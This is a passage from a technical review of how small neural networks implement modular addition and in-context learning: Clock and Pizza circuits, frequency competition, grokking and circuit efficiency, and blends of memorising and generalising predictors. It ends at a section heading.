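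| Frequency | Places between a and b | Pizza factor |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 29 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 19 | 0.53 |
| 44 | 23 | 0.34 |

The right answer's total is 0.90, and the best wrong answer's is 0.82. The lead of 0.07 is small, but the circle at frequency 17 alone would have given only 0.00015. This is the smallest lead the three frequencies together produce, and it occurs only when a − b is 26 or −26.

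### Circle isolation

In a test they call circle isolation, the MIT group again kept only one circle, which spans two principal components of the embeddings, and ran the network without retraining it. Model A was then 32.8% accurate, against 1.7% for guessing, but its accuracy dropped to zero at particular values of a − b, as the Pizza formula predicts. With three circles (six components), it reached 91.4%. Model B, the supposed Clock, reached 100% with its first six components, and its accuracy on a single circle did not depend on a − b.

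A footnote in the same paper gives the accuracy of Model A's three main circles as 99.7% instead of 91.4%. The appendix on the subject reports that all six of the network's circles together reach 100%, but it does not explain the discrepancy. Out of 3,481 questions, an accuracy of 91.4% leaves about 300 errors for the remaining circles to correct, while 99.7% leaves about ten.

Those remaining circles are the ones at twice the main frequencies, which the paper calls accompanying pizzas. Each contributes the same doubled-frequency term that Yip and colleagues found in their network. With w taken from the main circle, that term is proportional to

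−½ cos(w(2a − c)) − ½ cos(w(2b − c)),

which shows that the accompanying circle lowers the scores of two particular wrong answers, 2a and 2b. At a − b = 26, all three accompanying circles also raise the right answer. When a and b are close together, however, 2a and 2b are both close to a + b, and the circle lowers the right answer as well. It is therefore no surprise that the three accompanying circles alone reached only 16.7%. They work as a correction to the main circles, and if the footnote's 99.7% is right, Model A hardly needed it.

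### Majority voting

He and colleagues worked out how the neurons combine in their two-layer network of 512 ReLU neurons, trained with p = 23. After training, each neuron had a single frequency. All 11 possible frequencies were present, with an average of about 47 neurons each. Among neurons sharing a frequency, the phases φ were spread evenly around the circle.

For the mathematics they replaced the ReLU with squaring. The trained network tolerates this: with x² or |x| in place of the ReLU it still got every sum right, whereas with x or x³ its accuracy fell to about 4%, the level of guessing. With squaring, one neuron's contribution to the logit of c is proportional to

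cos²(w(a − b)/2) · [cos(w(a + b − c)) + 2 cos(wc + 2φ) + cos(w(a + b + c) + 4φ)].

The first term in the brackets is useful, but the second is twice as strong and unrelated to the sum, so a single neuron predicts the answer poorly. Only the two unwanted terms depend on φ, so they average to zero across a group of neurons whose phases are evenly spread. Three neurons with phases 120° apart are enough. The paper calls this majority voting, although the network adds up scores rather than counting votes.

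Adding the frequencies then removes most of the wrong answers. The sum of cos(wd) over all 11 frequencies is 11 when d = 0 and −½ for every other d, so the useful term gives a sharp peak at the right answer. The factor in front of it adds two false peaks. In convenient units, when a and b differ, the right answer scores 10.5, the answers 2a and 2b score 4.75 each, and all others score −1. Model A's accompanying circles lower the scores of these same two answers, 2a and 2b. They don't need to be lowered in this network, because the true peak is well above them and larger weights widen the gap.

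To measure how the number of frequencies affects the loss, He and colleagues built networks by hand with 128 neurons of fixed strength. The loss was 1.64 with one frequency, 0.60 with two, 0.03 with four, and practically zero with all 11. Spreading the phases mattered as much. The loss was 4.82 when a network had all 11 frequencies but its phases were confined to a fifth of the circle.

More neurons can make up for fewer frequencies. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that a ReLU network with random phases, drawn separately for a and b, gives the right sum with a probability that tends to 1 as the number of neurons grows. The proof allows any non-zero frequencies, so it covers a network whose neurons all share one frequency. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* reports that training occasionally produces such networks, but only at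 the edge of the range of workable training settings, and that their correct answers lead the alternatives by only a small margin.

### How a neuron gets its frequency

At the start of training, a neuron's random weights contain every frequency. He and colleagues describe what follows as a competition, or lottery. For each frequency in a neuron, let α be its strength in the incoming weights, β its strength in the outgoing weights, and D the mismatch between the outgoing phase and twice the incoming phase. While the weights are still small,

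dα/dt ≈ 2p · αβ · cos D

dβ/dt ≈ p · α² · cos D,

and D itself shrinks towards zero. A frequency grows faster the larger it already is and the better its phases match.

Each frequency grows independently, because its equations contain no other frequency, but small initial advantages widen quickly. Suppose two frequencies have matching phases and start with strengths 1 and 0.8, with α = √2 β in each. The equations imply that when the first has grown a hundredfold, the second has grown less than fivefold, and the ratio between them has risen from 1.25 to 26. A neuron's random starting weights therefore largely determine which frequency it ends up with.

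The formal proof assumes that all frequencies start with equal strength, and shows that the one with the smallest phase mismatch then very probably dominates. Only the equations and simulations support the effect of starting strength. The proof also assumes that neurons square their input instead of applying a ReLU, although ReLU networks showed nearly the same pattern, with slight leakage into multiples of the dominant frequency. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) reports the same outcome on a generalised version of the task, where one frequency survives in each neuron and the frequencies are about equally common.

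However, a neuron does not always end up with a single frequency. In *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition*, Memana (2026) studied a network with one ReLU neuron. From some starting weights the neuron switches off permanently, and from others it memorises a single entry of the addition table. In the basic examples of both outcomes, its final weights contain every frequency in equal amounts. These starting weights have a positive probability, but they must be rare when p is large, because the neuron must initially respond to only one of the p² inputs. The result shows that single-frequency neurons are not a universal law, but it gives little reason to doubt that they are the usual pattern in wide networks.

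### The approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem

The network in He et al. used all 11 of its possible frequencies, while Model A mainly used three of 29. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* traces this kind of difference to the architecture. A network with one hidden layer learns every frequency if each number has its own fixed input unit. Adding either trainable embeddings or a second hidden layer reduces the number of frequencies to a handful, though the researchers say they do not know why.

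They describe the resulting strategy as an approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. In the exact theorem, the modulus is a product of numbers with no common factor, and the remainders on division by those numbers determine the answer. For example, suppose the modulus is 91 = 7 × 13. If the answer leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7, it is one of 3, 10, 17 and so on. If it also leaves remainder 10 when divided by 13, it is one of 10, 23, 36 and so on, and the only number below 91 on both lists is 10.

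A prime such as 59 cannot be split in this way, so the paper replaces the exact lists with what it calls approximate cosets, sets of numbers near each other on one of the circles. At frequency 17, the set around the right answer c is c, c ± 7, c ± 14 and so on. At frequency 3, it is c, c ± 20 and so on. The network gives the highest score to the number near the centre of every set, which is c.

The paper also estimates how many frequencies this takes, assuming that a network chooses m frequencies at random and adds their cosines with equal weight. For the right answer to have an even chance of leading every other by at least 0.156m, m has to exceed the natural logarithm of p, which is 4.1 for p = 59 and only 8.5 for p = 4,999. The paper presents this as a theorem, but the argument is a heuristic, since it relies on an approximation to the cosine that the researchers call "quite bad" away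 from the peak. Stronger support comes from the experiments, in which the number of frequencies in trained networks closely followed a logarithmic curve across moduli from single digits to several thousand. Model A did well with three frequencies, whose ideal Clock scores give a lead of 0.35m.

The comparison with the theorem has a weakness. Knowing the remainder on division by 7 leaves 13 possible answers modulo 91, however precisely the remainder is known. With a prime modulus, every number has its own position on a circle, so one circle is enough to identify the answer, although it separates neighbours poorly. The logarithmic count also isn't evidence for this description over any other, because the calculation only adds up cosines at random frequencies and would be the same if the circles were described as noisy copies of a Clock.

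### One algorithm, or three, or six

*The Clock and the Pizza* describes the circles as an ensemble of copies. By that count, Model A runs three copies of the Pizza, or six if the accompanying circles are included. The paper on the Chinese Remainder Theorem counts the whole network's strategy as one algorithm. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also count one algorithm, though they treat each frequency as a separate circuit. These counts don't conflict because they are of different things.

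The removal test makes the question more concrete, because a network needs every step of a procedure but only one of several complete copies. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) removed frequencies from the input weights of networks trained with p = 31, which has 15 frequencies. Without the two strongest frequencies, the networks still got 83% of the held-out sums right. Keeping only the two strongest gave 23%, keeping four gave 57%, and keeping eight gave 97%. The frequencies are therefore partly interchangeable, but no single one is close to sufficient. Sager and colleagues say that all these networks use one algorithm, and they use "circuit" for the way its work is spread over the neurons.

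Model A's main circles come closer to being copies. One circle alone answers about a third of the questions correctly, nearly twenty times the rate of guessing, and it fails where its formula predicts. A circle could probably do better if training had not adjusted the remaining weights to work with all the circles at once. Each main circle therefore meets the definition of a candidate algorithm on the inputs it handles, and "parallel copies" fairly describes the three together. The accompanying circles do not qualify, because each lowers the right answer's score whenever a and b are close together on the main circle it accompanies.

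Evidence also suggests that the copies are not independent. Across 100,000 networks trained with a modulus of 91, a network with frequency 2 was less likely than usual to have frequency 1 or 4, according to the Chinese Remainder account. The account suggests that frequencies related in this way would raise the scores of the same wrong answers. Separately trained networks in an ensemble could not avoid such overlaps, because no network's training would depend on what the others had learned.

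## Memorising and generalising at the same time during training

Training can leave two different solutions in the same weights, one that memorises the training examples and one that applies the rule behind them. The best-known evidence comes from grokking, which Power and colleagues first reported in 2022. In grokking, a network fits its training examples early, fails on new ones for a long time, and then generalises quite abruptly.

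In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied a one-layer transformer that learned addition modulo 113. They trained it with weight decay on 30% of the 12,769 possible input pairs, using the full training set at every step, and tested it on the rest. The network soon got every training pair right, but its accuracy on the unseen pairs stayed low at first and reached nearly 100% only after about 10,000 steps.

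### Restricted and excluded loss

The finished network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), which Nanda and colleagues call its key frequencies. To see when these began to matter, they split the network's logits into two parts at earlier points in training. For each possible answer, the logits form a table with one entry per pair (a, b), and a two-dimensional Fourier transform expresses that table as a sum of waves in a and b.

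*Restricted loss* is the loss computed from only the constant term and the waves that make up cos w(a + b) and sin w(a + b) at the key frequencies, with everything else set to zero. A low value means the rule works by itself.

*Excluded loss* is the loss on the training pairs only, computed after removing the five key frequencies. Memorised answers follow no simple pattern in a and b, so they should spread over all the frequencies and survive the removal of these five. A low excluded loss therefore means that the network can answer its training pairs without the rule.

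The two measures divide training into three phases.

| Phase | Steps | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | falls | high | high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | rises | starts to fall | high |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | levels off | keeps falling | drops suddenly |

The evidence for a mixture comes from the middle phase. Training loss stays flat while excluded loss rises, so the network is relying more and more on the key frequencies to answer the training examples. Test loss stays high because the memorising part still adds wrong scores on unseen pairs. Test loss drops only in the cleanup phase, when weight decay, on this account, removes the memorising part. The sudden jump in test accuracy therefore follows a gradual change inside the network.

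The measures do not show that two complete solutions were ever present together, since one part weakens as the other grows. They also split the logits rather than the weights, and even a network with a single circuit would have logits on both sides of the split. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) reports the same order of events for other group operations, and Barez and colleagues still present the three-phase account as standard.

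The rule sometimes becomes visible later. Lin and Wang (2026), in *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, trained networks to judge whether two numbers are both even or both odd. The plateau lasted thousands of epochs, but restricted loss, adapted to this task, began to fall only about 50 epochs before test loss did.

They also changed the weight decay briefly at different points on the plateau. In their example run, changes before about epoch 5,000 shifted the time of generalisation in no consistent direction. After that, while test accuracy was still at chance, a stronger increase reliably made the network generalise earlier and a stronger decrease made it generalise later. Something in the network had therefore changed long before the change was visible in restricted loss. A slow fall in the overall size of the weights cannot explain this, because it stayed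 within about 4% of its starting value on the plateau.

### Circuit efficiency

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, proposed a reason why a generalising solution should replace a memorising one. A network that already gets every training example right can still lower its loss by making its logits larger, but this takes larger weights, which weight decay penalises. A circuit is more *efficient* than another if it produces logits of the same size with a smaller weight norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights). If the generalising circuit is more efficient but slower to learn, the network memorises first and later shifts to the generalising circuit.

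A memorising circuit should become less efficient as the training set grows, because it has to store something for each new example, whereas a general rule already covers new examples. To test this, Varma and colleagues trained some networks on random labels, which can only be memorised, and others on datasets large enough that the trigonometric rule supplied over 95% of the logits' norm. As the dataset grew, only the memorising networks needed larger weights to produce logits of a given size. The two circuits should therefore be equally efficient at some *critical dataset size*.

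The theory predicted that generalisation could be reversed, which the paper calls ungrokking. Varma and colleagues took networks that had generalised from the full dataset and continued training them on a small part of it. When that part was below a certain size, test accuracy collapsed to near zero, although the networks saw no new examples. The strength of the weight decay had almost no effect on this threshold. That also fits the theory, because stronger weight decay increases the penalty on both circuits in the same proportion.

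Near the critical dataset size, the theory allowed either a single dominant algorithm or a mixture with middling test accuracy, called semi-grokking. Varma and colleagues trained ten networks at each of 20 dataset sizes between 1,500 and 2,050 examples. At least six of the 200 networks clearly ended with partial generalisation, and the one they show in detail settled at 83% test accuracy. Many others plateaued temporarily. One, trained on 1,532 examples, stayed at about 55% for ten million epochs and then reached 100%.

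Partial accuracy is weaker evidence for a mixture than reversal is for the role of dataset size, because a rule that fails on some pairs would also produce partial accuracy. Varma and colleagues tried to measure the two parts directly by projecting the logits onto the trigonometric formula and treating the remainder as memorisation. They acknowledge that both circuits favour the right answer on training pairs, so the projection attributes some of the memorising circuit's contribution to the rule. They also say that they do not understand the algorithm behind memorisation, so the two-circuit account specifies only one of its two algorithms.

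The critical size also depends on the network's starting point. Networks trained from scratch reached a test accuracy of about 70% with about 2,000 examples, while networks that had already generalised kept that accuracy with only 800 to 1,000. Varma and colleagues conclude that the critical size is an oversimplified concept, because the starting point affects which circuits training finds.

### When weight decay keeps both

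A simplified calculation shows when a mixture should last. Suppose that two circuits have separate weights and give the same answer on every training example. Let them contribute logits w₁ and w₂. The training loss then depends only on the sum w₁ + w₂, so hold that sum fixed and ask which split has the lowest weight-decay cost,

c₁·w₁^α + c₂·w₂^α,

where the more efficient circuit has the smaller c, and α describes how fast the cost grows with the logit.

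If α is above 1, each further unit of logit costs more than the last, and the first unit from an unused circuit costs almost nothing. It therefore always pays to use both. At the best split, a small shift from one circuit to the other changes nothing, so c₁·w₁^(α−1) = c₂·w₂^(α−1), and

w₁/w₂ = (c₂/c₁)^(1/(α−1)).

With penalties of 1 and 2 and α = 1.5, the ratio is 2² = 4, an 80 to 20 split in favour of the circuit with the lower penalty. The total penalty is about 11% lower than using that circuit alone.

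If α is below 1, each further unit of logit adds a smaller penalty than the last, so the total is lowest when the circuit with the smaller penalty produces the whole logit. This is also the best split at α = 1, unless the two circuits have equal penalties, in which case every split gives the same total.

α depends on depth. If a circuit has L layers of weights and no biases, doubling all the weights multiplies its output by 2^L and its squared norm by 4. The squared norm therefore grows as the logit to the power 2/L, so α = 2/L. With one layer, α is 2, and two circuits with squared norms of 1 and 2 at the same logit reach a lasting split of 67 to 33. With two layers α is 1, and with more it is smaller, so depth favours a single circuit.

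Varma and colleagues prove a more general version of this rule. They allow any number of circuits, don't fix the sum in advance, and write κ for the L in the calculation above. They penalise the squared norm P² of each circuit, so only one circuit remains if κ is at least 2, and all remain if it is less. Their simulation of grokking uses κ = 1.2 and norms of 1 and 2. By their formula, its best final state mixes the generalising and memorising circuits 8 to 1, so the memorising circuit never completely disappears.

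Such a mixture would be hard to see in test accuracy. With the 80-to-20 split, a total logit of 10 and 113 possible answers, the right answer for an unseen pair has a logit of 8 if the memorising circuit adds its logit of 2 to a wrong answer. The network still chooses the right answer, but assigns it a probability of 96.2%, compared with 99.5% on training pairs. Accuracy falls only when the two contributions are nearly equal.

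The calculation also suggests why the rule may take over late in training. With three layers and a total logit of 1, the weight-decay penalty is 2 for memorising alone and 1 for the rule alone. But moving logit from the memorising circuit to the rule at first raises the penalty, which peaks at 2.08 when the rule supplies one ninth of the total. Weight decay helps the rule only after that point. This barrier would also fit the gap between the two critical sizes, because a rule already in place could survive on less data than it takes to establish one.

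The observed semi-grokking is harder to explain. Even a one-layer transformer passes its input through several weight matrices, which puts α well below 1, so only one circuit should have remained. The long pauses suggest that the networks may not have finished training. The two circuits may also have shared weights, although the calculation assumes they did not. *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (2025) suggests instead that memorising and generalising optima can coexist near the boundary, and that the weights may converge to either.

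The most important assumption is that the circuits agree on every training example. If each fails on examples that the other gets right, dropping either one raises the training loss, so both can last at any depth.

### Wrong labels and a lasting mixture

Incorrect training labels create this situation because the rule cannot reproduce them, so a network can fit them only by memorising. In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) took half of all pairs modulo 113, replaced up to 80% of those training labels with random wrong answers, and trained two-layer networks on the result. Sufficiently wide networks fitted both the wrong labels and the right ones.

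Liu and Lu then filtered each neuron by finding the strongest frequency in its output weights and keeping only that frequency in all its weights. The filtered network got nearly every test pair right, even when 80% of the labels were wrong and the unfiltered network's output was badly corrupted. The removed parts of the weights, run as a separate network, fitted most of the wrong labels but contributed little on the test pairs. So the network still contained both the generalising and the memorising solution after 200,000 epochs.

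This is stronger evidence than restricted and excluded loss, because the filter changes the weights instead of the logits. However, the outputs of the two filtered networks do not add up to the original output, because each neuron applies its ReLU to both parts together.

The two solutions also share neurons. When Liu and Lu kept or removed whole neurons based on their periodicity or strength, test accuracy improved much less than with the filter. Looking for two separate groups of neurons would therefore have missed most of the rule. *Reason to Rote* (2025) found a similar overlap in language models trained on noisy labels, where the circuits for generalising appeared to be subsets of the circuits for memorising. If so, memorisation builds on the general computation, and removing the shared part should damage both.

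### Three stages in one set of neurons

In ordinary grokking, where no labels are wrong, memorisation may not need a separate circuit. He and colleagues trained their two-layer network, with p = 23, on 75% of the pairs with a weight decay of 2. They also describe three stages, but have a different view of what the network has learned by the end of the first.

The first stage, memorisation, lasted until about step 2,200. By step 1,000 the network had learned the training pairs whose reverse, (b, a) for (a, b), was also in the training set, while its accuracy on the other training pairs had fallen to zero. It then learned the other pairs too. Test accuracy reached about 70% only because this network adds the embeddings of a and b, so it cannot distinguish a pair from its reverse. It failed on every test pair whose reverse was not in the training set.

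By this point, most neurons had begun to favour a single frequency, with noise at the others, because frequencies compete within each neuron. He and colleagues call this a perturbed Fourier solution. In the second stage, up to about step 10,000, the loss kept pushing the weights up while weight decay pruned the weaker frequencies, and test loss fell sharply. In the third stage, the training loss was almost zero and weight decay acted nearly alone. The weights shrank, and test accuracy rose slowly towards 100%.

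On this account, grokking cleans up one imperfect solution rather than replacing one circuit with another. The noise still has an effect distinct from that of the main frequencies, since the network stops making errors on unseen pairs as the noise disappears. But under the removal test, the noise would be a second algorithm only if it could answer the training pairs by itself, and nothing in this account suggests that it could. Running the noise alone at step 2,200, as Liu and Lu did with their remainder, would show whether it can in this network.

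The accounts also differ on weight size. The sum of squared weights fell throughout circuit formation in Nanda and colleagues' network, but kept growing until the third stage in He and colleagues' network. The networks differ in architecture, modulus and amount of data, so both descriptions may be right.

### Grokking without weight decay or memorisation

The efficiency account relies on weight decay, but networks can grok without it. Nanda and colleagues' networks needed some form of regularisation, but *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) cites modular-addition networks that generalised late without weight decay, while their weights grew. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) presents a model in which the delay also persists without weight decay. Varma and colleagues conceded in 2023 that such cases make their explanation incomplete. They suggested that gradient descent itself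 also tends to produce efficient circuits, though less strongly than weight decay does.

Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025), in *When Data Falls Short*, go further and say that their experiments refute the link to weight decay. They trained a network on arithmetic modulo 113 until it generalised, then trained a second network on arithmetic modulo 107 to match both the correct answers and the first network's output probabilities. The second network generalised from 20% of the pairs without weight decay, while its weights grew. Without the first network's output probabilities, training on 20% of the pairs did not lead to generalisation even after 30,000 iterations.

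This shows that the weights need not shrink. It is weaker evidence about the critical dataset size, because Varma and colleagues defined that size for training on the correct answers alone, whereas the first network's probabilities carry information that would otherwise have to come from extra examples. When Singh and colleagues trained networks on 30% of the pairs without these probabilities, the networks generalised with weight decay, but without it they did not generalise within 15,000 iterations.

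In *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026), networks that had generalised lost the ability after some ten million steps, on the original dataset and without weight decay. Circuit efficiency predicts a loss of generalisation (ungrokking) only on a smaller dataset, so it does not account for this result.

Other work supports parts of the account. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) tested the idea that grokking requires memorisation to be faster than generalisation. They measured how long transformers of many sizes took to memorise random labels and, separately, to generalise on modular division. Small networks generalised in less time than they needed to memorise, and showed no delay, even when they had enough capacity to store the whole training set. The size at which memorisation became faster tracked the size at which grokking first appeared, though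 with a consistent offset.

*Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) found that the amount of data affects the delay far more than the size of the network does. A 41% increase in data halved the time to generalisation, while doubling the width cut it only by a factor of 1.2. The idea that more data makes memorising harder predicts this result, but so do other explanations.

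*The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) suggests that circuits determine what a network learns and the weight norm determines when it generalises. For a given task and weight decay, networks generalised when the norm reached the same value to within 1 to 2%, even when the fraction of data used for training varied by a factor of two. The only evidence linking the norm to circuits is that both change at the same time.

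A delay in generalisation does not by itself show that a network memorised anything. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reproduces the delay in a model with no memorising solution, which learns some directions in the data and stalls before it learns others. The paper suggests that "grokking" may cover several distinct phenomena. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) reports that transformers that had grokked a reasoning task used the same internal paths as transformers that had not. Late training in the grokked transformers connected memorised facts to an existing circuit, so the facts and the circuit were parts of one procedure rather than competing ways to produce the same answer.

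## Predicting sequences from context: outputs that average several strategies

In-context learning is a transformer's ability to adapt to examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. To study it, researchers randomly draw a fixed set of tasks, from four to a few thousand. For every training sequence, they pick one of these tasks and generate new data from it, so the same tasks recur throughout training even though almost every sequence is new. The network can do well by recognising which training task produced the sequence (memorising) or by inferring the rule from the sequence itself (generalising). The number of training tasks is called the *task diversity*.

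Two groups have found that a network's outputs often lie between the outputs of these strategies, and that a weighted average of the strategies fits them closely. The close fit is weaker evidence for two mechanisms than it seems, even though it looks like an additive mixture.

### Two ideal predictors for an urn

The simplest of these tasks comes from *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025). An urn holds balls of several colours, the prompt lists balls drawn from it with replacement, and the network predicts the next one. In a hypothetical example with two colours, red and blue, each urn's share of red is a random number between 0 and 1. Training uses only two urns, one 30% red and one 60% red, equally often, and the prompt is four red balls.

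The memorising predictor M averages over the training urns and weights each by the probability that it would produce the prompt. These probabilities are 0.3⁴ = 0.0081 and 0.6⁴ = 0.1296, a ratio of 1 to 16, so the probability that the next ball is red is

M = (1/17) · 0.3 + (16/17) · 0.6 = 0.58.

The generalising predictor G averages over every urn that could have been drawn, whether or not it appeared in training. With a uniform distribution of urns, this amounts to adding one imaginary ball of each colour to the count:

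G = (4 + 1)/(4 + 2) = 0.83.

With m colours and n balls, of which n_k have colour k, the formula is (n_k + 1)/(n + m). (Wurgaft and colleagues print the denominator as the length of the sequence, but the probabilities then add up to more than 1.)

Both predictors apply Bayes' rule and differ only in the prior, the range of urns they treat as possible before the first ball. On sequences from the training urns, no predictor does better than M on average. On a new urn that is 90% red, M's predicted probability of red can never go above 0.6, while G's approaches 0.9 as the prompt gets longer.

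### A blend of four strategies

Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, used a harder task, in which order matters. A Markov chain moves between states with probabilities that depend only on the current state, and a table called the transition matrix lists those probabilities. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences 512 states long, generated by between 4 and 2,048 ten-state chains, and compared the networks with four candidate algorithms.

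| | Counts single states | Counts transitions |
|---|---|---|
| Averages the training chains | unigram retrieval | bigram retrieval |
| Uses the prompt alone | unigram inference | bigram inference |

Bigram retrieval corresponds to M. It weights each training chain by the probability that the chain would produce the observed transitions, then averages their predictions for the next state. Unigram retrieval does the same, but sets the weights by how often each state occurs, ignoring the order. Bigram inference corresponds to G and estimates the probability that state j follows state i as

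(1 + number of times j followed i) / (10 + number of times i occurred).

Unigram inference gives each state its frequency in the prompt, whatever the current state is.

Park and colleagues fitted the blend by giving the four algorithms non-negative weights that added up to 1. They chose the weights that minimised the average squared difference between the network's probabilities and the weighted sum of the algorithms' probabilities, using sequences from the training chains. They repeated the fit for every number of chains and every saved stage of training, and named the method linear interpolation of algorithms.

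The remaining squared error was about 0.001 in most conditions, whereas giving all ten states a probability of 0.1 would produce a squared error of about 0.08 on a typical row of a transition matrix. Park and colleagues also added four arbitrary predictors as a control, such as one that always gives state 0 a probability of 1, and these received almost no weight. The four algorithms are clearly relevant to what the networks compute.

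However, the blend fit worst at the boundaries where one algorithm was replacing another, with the error rising to about 0.005. A mixture should be easiest to see at these boundaries. Elsewhere, one algorithm has most of the weight, so a good fit there is weak evidence of a mixture.

### How the weights move

With 64 training chains, unigram inference dominated early in training. Bigram inference replaced it quite suddenly at around 600 steps, and performance on new chains improved sharply. After about 1,000 steps, bigram retrieval slowly took over, which further lowered the error on the training chains but made the network worse on new ones. With very few chains, the networks moved to retrieval without going through a bigram inference stage. With 2,048 chains, bigram inference still dominated when training ended after about 108,000 steps.

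Park and colleagues gave a network the repeating pattern 0, 1, 2, which a randomly drawn chain would hardly ever produce. The network continued the pattern with 100% accuracy while bigram inference dominated. After retrieval took over, it followed the most similar training chain instead, and its accuracy fell to a third.

Park and colleagues also fitted the weights on training chains only, and the resulting blend reproduced the rise and fall in performance on new chains. The networks always did slightly better on new chains than the blend predicted, which matters for the question of mechanisms below.

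Larger networks relied more on retrieval. Making the embeddings four times as wide, while keeping total computation the same, raised the number of chains needed for a bigram-inference stage from 64 to 1,024.

### A formula for the weights

Linear interpolation describes the weights but doesn't explain them, and it needs a new fit for every condition. Wurgaft and colleagues replaced the separate fits with a formula. Their prediction for a network's output is

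σ(η) · M + (1 − σ(η)) · G,

where σ(η) = 1/(1 + e^(−η)) turns any number η into a weight between 0 and 1. They treat training as if it were Bayesian inference about which predictor to use, so that η is the logarithm of the odds in favour of M:

η = γ · N^(1−α) · ΔL − ln 2 · (K_M^β − K_G^β).

The first term measures fit. N is the number of training steps, and ΔL is G's average loss on the training tasks minus M's, which is normally positive because M fits those tasks better. An ideal Bayesian learner would gain the same amount of evidence from every sequence, but neural networks learn more slowly as training goes on. Their loss falls roughly as a power of N, so the evidence in the formula grows only as N^(1−α).

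The second term measures complexity, K, which is the length in bits of the shortest program for a predictor. Nobody can compute K exactly, so Wurgaft and colleagues estimated it by compressing each predictor's code and stored data with four standard tools and taking the smallest result. K_M grows with task diversity because M has to store every training task, whereas K_G does not. The prior probability of a predictor is proportional to 2^(−K^β), where β sets how heavily complexity counts.

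Early in training the complexity term dominates and favours G. Evidence for M then accumulates until it outweighs the penalty. Suppose, for illustration, that α = 0.5, γΔL = 0.1 and the complexity term is 10, so that η = 0.1·√N − 10. For the prompt of four red balls, the formula then gives these predictions:

| Training steps | η | Weight of M | Probability of red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | −5 | 0.007 | 0.83 |
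| 10,000 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| 22,500 | 5 | 0.993 | 0.58 |

If more training tasks doubled the complexity term to 20, the halfway point would move from 10,000 steps to 40,000. In general it lies at

N* = (complexity term / γΔL)^(1/(1−α)),

so the time for which generalisation lasts grows faster than the complexity term. More tasks can also bring the predictions of M and G closer together, which shrinks ΔL and delays the change further.

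### Three task families and the agreement achieved

Wurgaft and colleagues tested the formula on three families of tasks, with 4 to 4,096 training tasks in each. The first was the urns, with 8 to 16 colours. The second was linear regression, in which the prompt gives inputs x with noisy outputs w·x, and each task has its own hidden vector w. For this family, M averages the training vectors, weighted by how well each fits the prompt, and G is ridge regression, which fits w to the prompt while shrinking it towards zero. The third was classification, in which the network labels a noisy item. M compares the item with all the training items and ignores the prompt, whereas G compares it with the items in the prompt and copies the label of the closest matches.

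The formula has three free parameters, α, β and γ. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted them once for each combination of prompt length, task size and network width, across 11 training runs with different task diversities. Linear interpolation would need over 900 weights for the same runs. They fitted the parameters on 80% of the combinations of training time and task diversity and tested the formula on the rest.

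Over 72 such sets of runs, the formula explained 97% of the variance in the networks' outputs for regression. Its average agreement with the networks was 0.92 for classification, and its average rank correlation with them was 0.97 for the urns. Variance explained and rank correlation are both lenient measures because M and G often give similar answers, just as the Clock and Pizza formulas share much of their variance. The formula's weights provide a stricter test. Wurgaft and colleagues measured how close each network was to M relative to G, which they had not used in the fit. This measure's correlation with the formula's weight was 0.98 or 0.99 in every family.

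They also confirmed three predictions on the urns:

- The move from G to M follows an S-shaped curve when plotted against N^(1−α). Each run's curve had its own fitted height, slope and midpoint, however, so this supports the shape more than the exact numbers.
- Behaviour changes fastest near the point where the two predictors have equal odds.
- The time until a network moves closer to M than to G grows faster than the number of tasks.

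Testing the third prediction required up to ten million training steps and a gradually decreasing learning rate. The two longest runs moved towards memorising more slowly than predicted. With a constant learning rate, some networks levelled off before reaching M, which the formula does not allow.

It also applies only after some initial training, since otherwise it would imply that an untrained network generalises perfectly. In three sets of classification runs, compressed code length did not reflect how easily transformers learn each predictor, so Wurgaft and colleagues multiplied the size of G's code by five to restore the fit. The main result still holds that two simple quantities predict most of the change in behaviour, but Wurgaft and colleagues do not explain how the network's weights produce that change.

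### Running several procedures and choosing among them

Bai, Chen and colleagues (2023) proved in *Transformers as Statisticians* that a transformer can run several learning algorithms and average their predictions, by constructing weights that do so. In one construction, the network divides the examples in the prompt into two groups, runs the algorithms on the first group and measures their errors on the second. It then outputs a weighted average of the predictions from the algorithms whose errors are close to the lowest. Once the predictions are available, three layers are enough to select among them. The output may blend several algorithms when they are nearly tied, but it comes from a single algorithm when that one is clearly best, even though the network has run them all.

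A second construction is an example of what this report calls switching by input. The network first tests whether every label in the prompt is 0 or 1, which a single attention layer with six heads can do. If they all are, the network performs logistic regression, a standard method for two-way classification. Otherwise, it performs linear regression.

Bai and colleagues also trained a transformer on regression problems with two noise levels, 0.1 and 0.5. The best amount of shrinkage in ridge regression is proportional to the square of the noise, so the noisier problems need 25 times as much. The trained network came close to the lowest possible error at both noise levels and did better than ridge regression with any single amount of shrinkage.

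The experiment shows that the network adapts, but not that it contains either construction. The network could run two ridge regressions and choose between them, or it could estimate the noise and adjust a single regression. The constructions also use a ReLU in the attention layers instead of the usual softmax. Like the two networks placed side by side in one, they prove only that suitable weights exist.

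### How far transformers match Bayesian prediction

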